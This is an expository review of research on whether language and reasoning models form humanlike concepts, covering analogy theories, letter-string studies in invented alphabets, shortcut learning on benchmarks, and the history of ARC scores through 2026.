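# Do AI Systems Acquire Humanlike Concepts and Understanding?

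## What would count as having a humanlike concept?

In cognitive science, a concept is a mental representation of a kind of thing, a relation or a situation that a person can apply to new cases. Whether machines can have concepts is one of the oldest questions in artificial intelligence (AI). In the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer project that gave the field its name, John McCarthy and his colleagues wanted to find out how machines could "form abstractions and concepts". Researchers are asking the question again because of language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text, and reasoning models, which are language models trained further to write out intermediate steps before they answer. These systems now score well on many tests that psychologists and computer scientists designed with human concepts in mind. Researchers disagree about what the scores mean, partly because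 they disagree about what counts as having a concept.

Most of the difficulty shows up in one puzzle from ConceptARC, a collection of coloured-grid puzzles that Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell presented in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023). Each puzzle consists of a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and one new grid. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to the new grid. In this puzzle, the starting grids hold several coloured shapes, and the change removes two of the shapes.

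Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, collected the rules that people and three reasoning models gave for such puzzles. People saw the puzzles as pictures, while the models received them as tables of digits, with an arbitrary digit for each colour. For one puzzle, a person wrote, "Simply remove the top object and the bottom object only." Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 gave much the same rule. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the rule of sorting the shapes by size, smallest first, breaking ties by colour digit, and deleting the first two. This rule fits all the examples but led to a wrong answer on the new grid.

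The person's rule is an abstraction because it captures what the examples share, the position of the shapes, and leaves out their irrelevant size and colour. Applying the rule to a new grid takes a simple analogy, which maps the relations in one situation onto another. Beger and colleagues call a rule "intended" when it matches the one the puzzle's designers had in mind, but they note that an unintended rule can still be correct.

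An unintended rule can even produce the right grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a strip. Claude's rule was to find the values that occur least often, sort them, and return the second smallest. This gave the right answer but ignored the colour's position in the strip. A pattern like this, which gives right answers on a test without the ability the test was designed to measure, is called a shortcut.

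Psychologists distinguish performance, the observed score, from competence, the general ability that the score is meant to reflect. A shortcut can produce a high score without that ability, while someone who fully understands the intended rule may still make a mistake when filling in the cells.

A single odd rule is weak evidence about a model, though. When Beger and colleagues ran 48 test cases three times each, the rule fell into the same category every time in only slightly more than half of the cases. Also, no one has given people the digits instead of the picture, and they might sort by colour number too.

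### Why a right answer leaves the method open

Developers train a language model in stages. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes the main stage, in which the model has to predict hidden parts of passages from an enormous body of text, including large parts of the web. After each attempt, the training procedure adjusts the network's parameters, which number in the billions or more, to improve the prediction slightly. Developers then usually train the model further on feedback about its answers, so that it does what users want.

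A reasoning model goes through an additional round of training. It writes out long solutions to problems whose answers a computer can check, typically in mathematics and programming, and training makes the solutions that ended in a correct answer more likely. Some developers also grade the individual steps, but the reward depends mostly on the final answer.

Training strengthens whatever internal process lowers the prediction error or raises the share of correct answers, whether or not it matches the rule a person would use. That process may be much like a human concept, because concepts are an efficient way of getting answers right, or it may be a large collection of correlations that no person would notice.

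There are well-documented cases of models doing well on a test by relying on superficial cues. Mitchell and Krakauer describe one involving BERT, an early language model, on a test of argument comprehension. Each item gave a short argument, for example that felons should be allowed to vote, and two statements, only one of which was consistent with it. BERT scored close to humans, but a research group then noticed that words such as "not" helped predict the right statement. When researchers altered the items so that these cues no longer worked, BERT's performance fell to roughly chance.

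An even clearer example is RAVEN, a set of computer-generated puzzles modelled on a standard intelligence test, in which the solver chooses one of eight figures to complete a pattern. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (Mitchell, 2021) explains that each wrong option differed from the right one in a single attribute, so a solver could find the right option by choosing the one with the most common shape, shading and size. One group trained a network on the eight options alone, without the pattern, and it scored about 90%. College students working on the full puzzles had scored about 84%.

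ConceptARC is designed to keep shortcuts of this kind from working. Moskvichev and colleagues chose 16 simple concepts and built ten puzzles by hand for each, with three test grids per puzzle. For sameness, one puzzle requires keeping only the objects that have the same shape, another requires keeping the lines that run in the same direction, and a third requires comparing the two halves of a grid. A trick that solves one of these is unlikely to solve the rest. This seems the right way to test for a concept from behavior alone. Success across such a range is much better evidence than success on any one item, though it isn't proof. Mitchell and Krakauer worry that very large models could pick up subtle correlations that let them pass any test of this sort without having the concept, which is why researchers have also begun to examine the rules that models state and their internal workings.

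### Analogy as the alignment of relations

Judging whether a model's concepts are humanlike requires an account of human concepts. The psychologist Dedre Gentner set out one of the most influential in *Structure-Mapping* (1983). In her theory, people who draw an analogy carry over the relations between things and discard the things' own properties. Her recurring example compares the atom to the solar system. The familiar side of the comparison (the solar system) is called the base, and the side it explains (the atom) is called the target.

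The theory starts by matching objects in the base, $b_i$, with objects in the target, $t_i$: the sun with the nucleus, a planet with an electron. An attribute $A$ is a statement about one object, such as "the sun is yellow". A relation $R$ holds between two or more objects, as in "the planet revolves around the sun". A higher-order relation $R'$ links whole statements, as when one fact causes another. Three mapping rules follow:

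$$A(b_i) \not\rightarrow A(t_i)$$

$$R(b_i, b_j) \rightarrow R(t_i, t_j)$$

$$R'(R_1(b_i,b_j),\, R_2(b_k,b_l)) \rightarrow R'(R_1(t_i,t_j),\, R_2(t_k,t_l))$$

In Gentner's account, people interpreting an analogy drop the attributes of the objects, try to keep the relations between them, and prefer relations that belong to a connected system. Gentner calls this last preference systematicity. For example, the sun is both hotter and more massive than a planet. People who hear the analogy between the solar system and the atom conclude that the nucleus is more massive than the electron, but not that it is hotter. According to Gentner, this is because mass is connected to force, distance and motion, so that changing one changes the others, whereas heat plays no part in that system.

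The theory also explains how an analogy can turn into a concept. Comparing the atom to the solar system means ignoring details such as the sun's colour, but calling the atom a central-force system doesn't, because that description is already abstract. Gentner treats the two kinds of comparison as points on a continuum. Gentner (2025) reports in *Analogy* that children and adults often keep the structure two cases share as a general schema, especially when they have a name for it.

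The same article gives a reason not to hold machines to an idealised human standard. People are good at mapping two situations presented side by side, but much worse at thinking of a relevant earlier case unprompted. In one experiment, participants had to make a persuasive case about a situation and could draw on popular films they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. Seventy per cent used the film when the situation resembled it on the surface, compared with 30% when the situation matched it only in its underlying relations.

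### Concepts that bend

Gentner and her colleagues turned the theory into a program, the Structure-Mapping Engine, which finds the best match between two descriptions already written in logical form. Mitchell objects that this leaves out the hard part, which is choosing the descriptions. For example, Joe Biden called himself a "bridge" to a future generation of leaders. A programmer might describe the Golden Gate Bridge as a relation among three things, the bridge and the land on either side, and Biden's bridge as a relation between two, himself and the next generation. The engine's rules would then not match them, though any listener understands the comparison. In Mitchell's view, people settle on a description of two situations while comparing them, rather than beforehand. The engine's designers have replied to this criticism, and some versions can revise a description after a poor match,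 though only to a limited extent.

A rival view comes from Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, who has defined a concept as "a package of analogies". On this view, the concept of a bridge has no fixed boundary. It stretches from river crossings to bridge loans, the bridge of a song and bridging the gender gap, and having the concept consists in stretching it this way. In the 1980s Hofstadter and Mitchell, then his student, built a program called Copycat to show how such stretching might work, using analogies between strings of letters. If **abc** changes to **abd**, most people would say that **pqrs** changes to **pqrt**. For **ppqqrrss**, a natural answer is **ppqqrrtt**, which requires treating each pair as if it were a letter. For **xyz**, the rule can't be applied as it stands because no letter follows z. One solution is to read the string from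 the other end, replace "next letter" with "previous letter", and answer **wyz**. Hofstadter calls such a substitution a conceptual slippage.

Copycat handles these problems with four interacting parts. A network holds concepts such as letter, group and successor, with shorter links between more closely related concepts. A workspace holds the strings and any structure found in them so far. Many small agents add structures to the workspace and sometimes destroy them. When they find an instance of a concept, that concept becomes active in the network, activates its neighbours, and triggers a search for further instances. A "temperature" controls how random the process is, starting high and falling as the program finds more coherent structure. The program describes the strings and compares them at the same time, and each process affects the other.

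Mitchell acknowledges that she and Hofstadter wrote Copycat's concepts in by hand, so the program shows how one might adapt a concept but not how one might acquire it. She also notes that it never has to recall a relevant case from memory. Language models, by contrast, acquire everything from data, but nobody can directly read what they have acquired.

### Core knowledge

A different tradition studies where human concepts begin. Spelke and Kinzler (2007), in *Core knowledge*, argue that human thought rests in part on four early systems, for objects, actions, number and space, and perhaps on a fifth for social partners. Each system applies only to certain things. Spelke (2013) notes that young infants expect an object to persist and to move when something touches it, but have no consistent expectations about shadows or piles of sand. According to Spelke (2000), many other animals appear to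 have very similar systems, which suggests a long evolutionary history. Susan Carey also holds that children start from innate core systems, but emphasizes how they later build new systems of representation that can express things the old ones could not. Scientific American has described Spelke's theory as "bold, if still controversial", and psychologists still argue over how much of this knowledge is innate.

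François Chollet built this theory into the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the set of grid puzzles on which Moskvichev and colleagues modelled ConceptARC. He assumed that a solver would start with notions of objects, small numbers and basic geometry, and would need no other knowledge. The puzzles also rely on the assumption that a simple rule made of these notions is better than a complicated one. Without such assumptions, there would be no reason to prefer "remove the top and bottom objects" to Gemini's sorting procedure, since both fit the examples. Which answer counts as right therefore depends on seeing the grid roughly as people do.

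*Precis of the origin of concepts* (Carey, 2011) distinguishes what determines a concept's meaning from what a person believes about the things that fall under it. A person must have some concept of a whale to believe, wrongly, that whales are fish. A model's false statement about bridges is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the concept of a bridge. A failure to tell bridges from tunnels would be much stronger evidence.

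### What "understanding" can mean

In Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Training AI to Think With Analogies*, Mitchell calls "understand" a suitcase word, one whose meaning nobody agrees on. The word has at least four meanings.

One criterion for having a humanlike concept is using it reliably in new cases. A person who understands "above" can apply the word to unfamiliar grids, shelves and army ranks. Behavioural tests can measure this if they vary the cases enough.

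Another possible criterion is the right internal organisation. Mitchell and Krakauer hold that human understanding rests on concepts, which they describe as internal models of categories, situations, events and oneself, with knowledge of what causes what. These models let people predict, explain, and work out what would have happened if things had been different. If understanding requires such models, behaviour alone cannot settle whether a system understands. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, points out that on model-based accounts a system may lack understanding if it has no satisfactory internal representations or world model.

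Understanding can also mean that one's words are about something. In an interview with Quanta Magazine, Mitchell complained that structure-mapping programs could match "revolves around" in one description with "revolves around" in another without having any model of what revolving is. The symbols were well organised but had no meaning to the program.

Lastly, there is conscious grasp, the felt sense of understanding something. Mitchell and Krakauer report the argument that a language model can use the word "tickle" but has no body and has never felt the sensation. This argument combines two separate questions, whether the model's word refers to tickling and whether the model knows what tickling feels like. The discussion below covers use, organisation and aboutness, but not conscious grasp, because the experiments on concepts do not measure it.

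A system might also have genuine concepts that are not humanlike. Mitchell and Krakauer take this possibility seriously and point to AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts protein structures and seems to have an "alien" form of intuition about them. They ask whether it would still make sense to call a system's correlations shortcuts if they supported abilities equivalent to human understanding. It probably would not. A model that misses the human rule has failed a test of whether its concepts are humanlike. Showing that it has no concept at all would also require showing that its own rule fails on new cases.

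In grid puzzles these two failures are hard to tell apart, because a human designer decides what counts as breaking down, whereas for proteins that depends on nature. But there are practical reasons to care about humanlike concepts in particular. Beger and colleagues argue that systems that work with people need abstractions people share, both to generalise as their users expect and to explain themselves.

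### Where researchers stood in 2022

In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked language researchers whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Researchers split almost evenly on this deliberately modest claim, with 51% agreeing. For models that also had access to images or other kinds of data, 67% agreed. Mitchell and Krakauer cited the survey in their 2023 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

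The 51% figure comes from the 327 survey respondents who had published at least two recent papers in the field's main venues, not from all 480 people who completed the survey, as Mitchell and Krakauer report. Those 327 were about 5% of the researchers who met that publication criterion. Among respondents in the United States, 61% agreed, compared with 31% in Europe. Americans were heavily overrepresented, so a more balanced sample might well have leaned towards "no". The survey records opinion only as of May and June 2022, before ChatGPT and reasoning models.

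Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and told respondents to use whatever definition they thought the field should adopt. Some respondents on opposite sides of the 51% to 49% split may therefore have agreed about the machines but disagreed about what the word means. Respondents were less divided on a related question, with only 36% saying that text-only tests could, even in principle, measure how well a model understands language.

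## Can AI systems solve analogies in unfamiliar symbols?

Letter-string analogies, the puzzles that Hofstadter and Mitchell built Copycat to solve, later became the main test case in a dispute over whether language models can reason by analogy. They require almost no knowledge of the world, and a researcher can make them unfamiliar just by changing the alphabet.

In the normal alphabet, if **abcd** changes to **abce**, what does **ijkl** change to? Only the last letter of **abcd** has changed, from d to e. The solver could describe this change as "replace the last letter with e", but most people prefer "replace the last letter with the next letter in the alphabet". The letter after l is m, so the answer is **ijkm**.

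Now suppose the alphabet runs x y l k w b f z, followed by the other eighteen letters in a jumbled order. If **xylk** changes to **xylw**, what does **lkwb** change to? Again, only the last letter has changed, from k to w. These letters are far apart in the normal alphabet, so the solver has to check the new one to see that w comes right after k. The rule is the same as before. To apply it, the solver has to find the letter after b in the new alphabet, which is f, and resist the habit of following b with c. The answer is **lkwf**.

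The invented alphabet therefore adds two look-ups and requires the solver to suppress the habit of using the normal alphabet, but the rule and the mapping stay the same. The wrong answer **lkwc** would suggest that the solver had slipped back into the normal alphabet, and **lkww** that the solver had copied the w literally.

Researchers call solving analogies in an unfamiliar alphabet a counterfactual task, meaning a familiar problem with an arbitrary convention changed so that remembering the usual version doesn't help. Someone who has the concept "next in order" should do about as well in the unfamiliar alphabet as in the usual one.

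### GPT-3 against college students

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with people, mostly students at the University of California, Los Angeles, on four kinds of analogy. GPT-3 had no training on the tasks. One kind was letter-string problems, which all used the normal alphabet. They involved six types of change, such as replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, removing a repeated letter, or sorting a jumbled string. In harder problems, the target string looked different from the example, for instance because it had doubled letters, ran backwards, or consisted of words such as "cold cool warm".

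GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 students, and its odds of answering correctly were about 1.8 times theirs. It also tended to fail on the same types of problem as the students, and both did worse as the target string grew less like the example.

One of the other tests used digit matrices, which are three-by-three grids of digits with one cell missing. If the rows are 2 5 6, 5 6 2, and 6 2 followed by a blank, the answer is 5, because every row contains the same three digits. GPT-3 outscored the 40 students on this test as well. That result is the paper's best evidence that GPT-3 wasn't relying on memorised answers, because Webb and colleagues invented the task for the study.

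On verbal analogies of the form "A is to B as C is to what?", GPT-3 matched or beat people on three of four problem sets. Such problems can be easier than they look, though, because word association sometimes gives the right answer. It can also give a wrong one. Asked what belongs to a chicken as a stable belongs to a horse, young children often say "egg", which is associated with chickens but isn't where they live. Johnson, ter Veen and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models solve verbal analogies like children do?*, compared eight models with 14,006 Dutch children aged 7 to 12 on 872 such analogies. The models did at least as well as the children, but this result changed when the researchers controlled for association. They concluded that the models relied heavily on association, although it didn't fully explain the scores.

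GPT-3 was weakest on stories. It was given one story and had to pick which of two others was analogous. Both had similar events, but only one had the same pattern of causes. The students clearly outperformed GPT-3, and 15 of the 54 chose correctly every time. When the stories also had different characters and settings, GPT-3 was not reliably better than chance, though GPT-4 did better in preliminary testing.

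Webb and colleagues also tested GPT-3 on a classic analogy problem. A doctor has to destroy a tumour with rays, but a ray strong enough to do so would damage the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. GPT-3 found this solution only after it was given a story about a general who splits up his army to attack a fortress along several roads. When the researchers added two irrelevant stories, GPT-3 missed the solution until they prompted it to consider the earlier stories. People show the same pattern. This was a qualitative check on a few problems, so it is weaker evidence than the matrix results.

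The letter-string result has replicated less well than the matrix result. de Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, repeated parts of the study with Mixtral-8x7B, a model whose parameters are public. They reproduced the reported effects on matrices and stories, but Mixtral did not beat people on letter strings.

### Changing the alphabet

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that letter-string problems appear on the web, so GPT-3 might have seen similar ones in training. Webb and colleagues had acknowledged this during peer review. To test this possibility, Hodel and West wrote problems in the jumbled alphabet used above. They also used larger steps, so that **xylk** changed to **xylb**, skipping w.

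In four of the six problem types, GPT-3 got fewer than 10% of these problems right. The exceptions were removing a repeated letter and sorting, which only require deleting or rearranging letters already in the string. The 121 undergraduates who took the same test did about as well as on the original problems. So GPT-3 seems to have had trouble producing a letter that it could find only by consulting the new order.

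Lewis and Mitchell ran a more systematic comparison, which they first reported in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* and extended to other kinds of analogy in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). In the second paper, they made 28 alphabets by rearranging 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, along with "alphabets" of symbols that aren't letters. They gave analogy problems in these alphabets to 263 people recruited online and to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

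On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% right. GPT-3 got 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well in every alphabet, but the models did worse as the alphabet became less familiar, and worst with symbols.

People did much worse on harder problems. Their accuracy fell to 36% when the target string differed from the example in one further way, such as running backwards, and it dropped substantially again when the alphabet consisted of symbols. With three such differences, people scored 26% and GPT-4 scored 20%. The contrast between robust humans and brittle models therefore holds for easy problems but largely disappears on difficult ones. What counts as "human-level" also depends on which people are tested, since Lewis and Mitchell's participants did better than the Los Angeles students on the simplest problems in the normal alphabet.

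Lewis and Mitchell also checked whether the models could read the new alphabets by asking which letter came after or before a given one. GPT-4 always named the next letter correctly. For letters that had moved, it named the preceding letter correctly 97% of the time. These results bear on the argument about counting below.

### Moving the blank, swapping the stories

The missing cell in Webb and colleagues' digit matrices was always at the bottom right. Lewis and Mitchell put it in a random position, which keeps the rules the same and hardly changes the puzzle for a person. The 301 participants and two models had the following accuracies.

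| | Original matrices | Blank in a random position | Symbols instead of digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 77% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81% | 48% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 48% | 79% |

Both models beat people on the original matrices but did far worse than people when the blank was moved. GPT-4 correctly identified where the blank was in all nine positions, so misunderstanding the format can't explain its drop. A likely reason is that filling in the last cell is ordinary text prediction, while filling in a middle cell also requires using what comes after it. If so, GPT-3's success on a new task, which looked like strong evidence of general ability, depended partly on a layout that happened to suit a text predictor.

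However, replacing the digits in the matrices with symbols made almost no difference, so unfamiliar symbols alone don't explain the models' failures. In the matrices, the solver only has to tell whether symbols are the same or different, while the letter strings also require using an order the solver has just learned.

For the stories, Lewis and Mitchell used the same 18 problems as Webb and colleagues. In one of them, a mule finds some pears that look rotten and wants to get some to check, but they are too high for him, and he is disappointed. In the analogous story, a girl thinks some records look bad and wants to buy them to check, but can't afford them. The decoy has the same events with the causes rearranged. The girl wants the records, can't afford them, and then decides that they are probably boring anyway.

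GPT-4 chose correctly in all 18 cases when the right story came first, but in only 13 of 18 when it came second. The order made no difference to the human participants, who were right 78% of the time either way. Overall, GPT-4 was more accurate than people, at 86%. When Lewis and Mitchell reworded the right answers so that they no longer echoed the original story sentence by sentence, GPT-4 fell to 72% and people to 70%. Eighteen stories are too few to show that rewording hurts GPT-4 more than it hurts people. The order effect is more informative, because an answer's position has nothing to do with whether it is analogous.

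In an article from the University of Amsterdam, Lewis said the results suggest that the models' reasoning is "less about true abstract understanding and more about pattern matching". This fairly describes how these models failed, but the experiments covered only models from one company, answering directly from simple prompts. The paper's final title, *Evaluating the robustness of analogical reasoning in GPT models* (2025), makes the limit to one company's models clearer than the original title did.

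### Is failing to count a failure of analogy?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) offered a different explanation of the jumbled-alphabet results in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argued that solving these problems requires counting along the new alphabet to find each letter's position, and that language models were known to count badly. On this view, GPT-4 understood the analogies but made mistakes in counting.

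To test this, the researchers used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run computer code. In the example above, code can replace each letter with its position, turning **xylk** into 1 2 3 4 and **xylw** into 1 2 3 5. **lkwb** becomes 3 4 5 6, so the answer is 3 4 5 7, which converts back to **lkwf**. They didn't tell GPT-4 to do this or mention that positions mattered.

GPT-4 did about as well as people when it could run code, but got only 21.7% right without it. The version that could run code scored 22.5% when the researchers told it not to, so the improvement came from running code. Asking GPT-4 to reason in words before answering helped somewhat, but left it well below people. Of the wrong answers from the version with code, 38% followed a valid alternative rule, close to the 39% that Lewis and Mitchell had found among human errors. The sample was fairly small. In the 2024 preprint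 of the reply, Webb and colleagues say they scored 120 of these solutions by hand and reran GPT-4 whenever it declined to answer, until it gave one.

Lewis and Mitchell, responding to the preprint, denied that the problems require counting, since a person can see that f comes after b without knowing that b is the sixth letter. They added that Hofstadter and Mitchell had designed letter strings to involve no arithmetic.

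Lewis and Mitchell seem to be right on this point. The worked example needs two look-ups and no numbers, and GPT-4 could do the look-ups when asked directly. Even the problems with larger steps require moving only two places along a list. But Webb and colleagues added a result to the published version of their paper that helps show where GPT-4 goes wrong. When they asked it for the interval between two letters of the jumbled alphabet, which were never more than two places apart, it was right only 10.8% of the time.

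These findings are compatible, although they come from different versions of GPT-4 and different alphabets. Saying what comes after k is easier than recognising how k and w are related. A letter-string problem requires both, and recognition comes first, because the solver must find a relation before applying it to a new string. In Gentner's theory, relations are what an analogy carries over, and Mitchell has long argued that finding the right description is the hard part. So a solver who can't see that w follows k lacks part of the ability to make analogies, and calling that part "counting" understates its importance.

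The code gave GPT-4 the order of the new alphabet in a form it could use. GPT-4 supplied the rest, including the idea of turning letters into numbers, which no one had suggested. Webb and colleagues point out that people also solve unfamiliar problems by recasting them as familiar ones. This seems a good reply to the claim that GPT-4 was only repeating its training data, since retrieving similar problems wouldn't explain why it translated these. But the result doesn't show that GPT-4 on its own had a concept of "next" that it could apply to any ordered list. Nor does the reply explain the drop in performance when the blank moved in the digit matrices, which seems to have little to do with counting.

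### Eight-year-olds and four models from 2024

If jumbled alphabets demanded a special skill with positions, one would expect young children to struggle with them too. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2026) tested 42 children aged 7 to 9, 62 adults, and four models released in 2024, running each model 55 times. All three groups attempted five problems in the Latin alphabet, the same five in Greek letters, and the same five in a made-up list of keyboard symbols that began `* @ % ! ^ # ~ $ {`. In the easiest symbol problem, `* @` changes to `* %`, so `~ $` should change to `~ {`. The researchers told the children that the unfamiliar characters were a secret code.

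| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 (Anthropic) | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 27B (Google) | 60% | 39% | 14% |

The children made many mistakes, but no more with symbols than with letters they knew. Three of the four models scored above the children in the Latin alphabet, but all four scored well below them on symbols. The change in scores between alphabets is more informative here than the scores themselves. An eight-year-old who gets a third of the problems wrong in any alphabet seems to have a general but imperfect grasp of the relations, whereas a model that scores 85% in one alphabet and 48% in another seems to have learned "next" largely from one particular sequence.

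Stevenson and colleagues ran two further tests to find out where the models went wrong. When asked directly for the letter one or two places away from a given letter, Claude 3.5 did well in all three alphabets, even though its accuracy on the analogies fell. Knowing the order was therefore not enough for Claude to solve the analogies, which fits the distinction between naming the next letter and recognising a relation. Llama's errors may have a simpler explanation, since it also did badly when asked directly about the symbols.

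The researchers then tested each rule separately. All the models could apply every rule in the Latin alphabet, and in any alphabet they could repeat a character, which doesn't depend on order. With symbols, they had trouble moving backward or moving two places, and only some could reliably move one place forward. Stevenson and colleagues connect this to the models being trained to predict what comes next. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in small models even in the normal alphabet. Given two worked examples, the models solved most problems that moved a letter forward, but a small Gemma model was right only 23.6% of the time when the letter moved backward.

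The models also made different mistakes from people. If **ab** changes to **acc**, a literal solver will change **gh** to **gcc** instead of **gii**. This literal rule fits the example, as the unintended rules did in the grid puzzles. According to Stevenson and colleagues, the models gave literal answers between 5% and 21% of the time, while the adults and children gave none.

In a smaller follow-up, the researchers put the symbols in order of their Unicode values, the numbers computers use to identify characters. Claude's accuracy rose from 40% to 72%, the same as its accuracy in Greek, but GPT-4o's didn't change. The two orders are equally arbitrary to a child, but Claude may have benefited because lists in Unicode order are common in its training data. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models (2025)* reports something similar for another Llama model, whose accuracy fell steadily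 as the alphabet became less like the usual one.

Stevenson and colleagues conclude that the models couldn't form a working representation of a new alphabet on the spot. Their data support this, but the study limited each answer to ten tokens, or roughly ten short pieces of text. The models therefore had no room to work anything out in writing, whereas the children could look back at the list and think. The study shows that these four models lacked an immediate grasp of order in a new alphabet, but it didn't test what they could do with room to reason.

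### What is known about newer models

All the failures described so far concern older models, none of which is a reasoning model. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and the version tested here is from 2022. The GPT-4 versions are from 2023 and early 2024, and the models compared with the children are from 2024. There appears to be no published test of a reasoning model from 2025 or 2026 on letter strings in an invented alphabet, so we can't be confident that the weakness persists.

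There is some reason to think that it doesn't, at least on the simple problems. Reasoning in words already helped GPT-4 a little, and newer models use it much better. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) includes a test in which six models counted how often a letter occurs in a word, sometimes an invented one such as "waspbewwy". Their accuracy rose from 80.3% without reasoning to 99.3% with it. Counting letters requires similar care with individual characters, though it doesn't involve finding relations in a new alphabet. A model that can write out the list and check each step should be able to get from **xylk** to **lkwf**, and it would be surprising if the best current systems often failed.

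Success on such a problem would also mean less now than it would have in 2023. Hodel and West's alphabet is on the web, along with the problems and in some cases the answers, so a fair test would need new alphabets, new rules, and variations that no one has trained for, like the random blank in the digit matrices.

Whether AI systems can solve analogies between very different domains may be harder to settle. In *ARCANA*, Chen, Wang and Wang (2026) built coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver must apply a relation from a real-world object or physical phenomenon. They report that people solve these puzzles reliably and that a range of language models do distinctly worse. Looking up the next item in a list won't solve them, because the puzzles don't specify which features of the grid stand for what.

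## Do high scores on ARC puzzles show humanlike abstraction?

ARC, François Chollet's set of grid puzzles, is the best-known attempt to measure abstraction in machines. AI systems did badly on it for its first five years. They now solve nearly all of the original puzzles, and in September 2026 an OpenAI model scored 99.9% in one test on ARC's newest version. Whether such scores show humanlike abstraction depends on Chollet's argument for the puzzles and on whether today's systems meet its conditions.

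### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence unless we know how the skill came about. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can usually learn other things too. The developers of a chess program can get the same skill by building in the knowledge or supplying a vast number of practice games, which Chollet calls "buying" skill. With unlimited amounts of either, developers can reach any level of performance on one task with a system that can do nothing else.

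Chollet therefore defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over some range of tasks. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks that neither could have known about in advance, the one that ends up more skilled counts as more intelligent. He claimed only that this definition leads to a usable test, not that it is the only valid one.

Each ARC puzzle has its own rule, so memorising one shouldn't reveal the rule for another. The solver sees only a few examples of each rule. The puzzles assume only core knowledge, so Chollet ruled out words, arrows and other learned symbols.

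Under this design, a high score suggests humanlike abstraction, because a solver with only three examples and core knowledge would probably need to find roughly the rule a person would find. But a solver that knows much more may have other ways to succeed, and Chollet wrote that testers should not use such a test on systems with more extensive prior knowledge. Language models have such knowledge because their developers train them on much of the web.

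### The puzzles and how testers score them

According to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), a puzzle consists of at least two example pairs, typically three, and one or more test grids. The solver has to produce the whole output grid, including its size, and a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong. In the official competitions, a solver gets two attempts. People average 64% on one of the public sets. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps this format but uses rules with several interacting steps. People need about five minutes per puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for the original set, now called ARC-AGI-1.

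ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but nobody explains the controls or the goal (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*). *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) presents the switch to games as the first major change of format since 2019, and says that success requires exploration, planning, memory and the ability to work out a goal.

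The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the system needs $a$, its score for that level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap on the credit for beating the baseline. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, a system that completes the first three levels at the human pace and then gets stuck scores 40%.

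The Foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games. It had ten members of the public try each game and kept only those that at least two people completed, so the claim doesn't mean a typical person can solve them all.

### From 20% to 99.9%

| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Competition winner | about 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | Best competition result | 53.5% |
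| ARC-AGI-1 | late 2024 | OpenAI's o3, preview version | 76% to 88% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Competition winner | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | at release, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, set-up with OpenAI's features | 99.9% |

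The competition results and the 0.5% come from the Foundation's paper, and the o3 scores come from Beger and colleagues. The July results are in the Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the September results are in its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The ARC-AGI-1 scores come from different hidden sets of puzzles, so small differences between them mean little.

The two scores for GPT-6 Astra come from the same model on the same day. They differ because of the harness, the software that shows the model each screen, keeps a record of earlier turns and passes on its moves. The 62.7% comes from a harness that treats every company's model alike, and the Foundation uses this figure to compare models. The 99.9% comes from a harness with features that OpenAI designed to manage context, the information available to the model at each turn. The harness probably mattered so much because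 games can run for many turns, and a player that loses track of what it has tried will waste actions, which the squared formula penalizes heavily.

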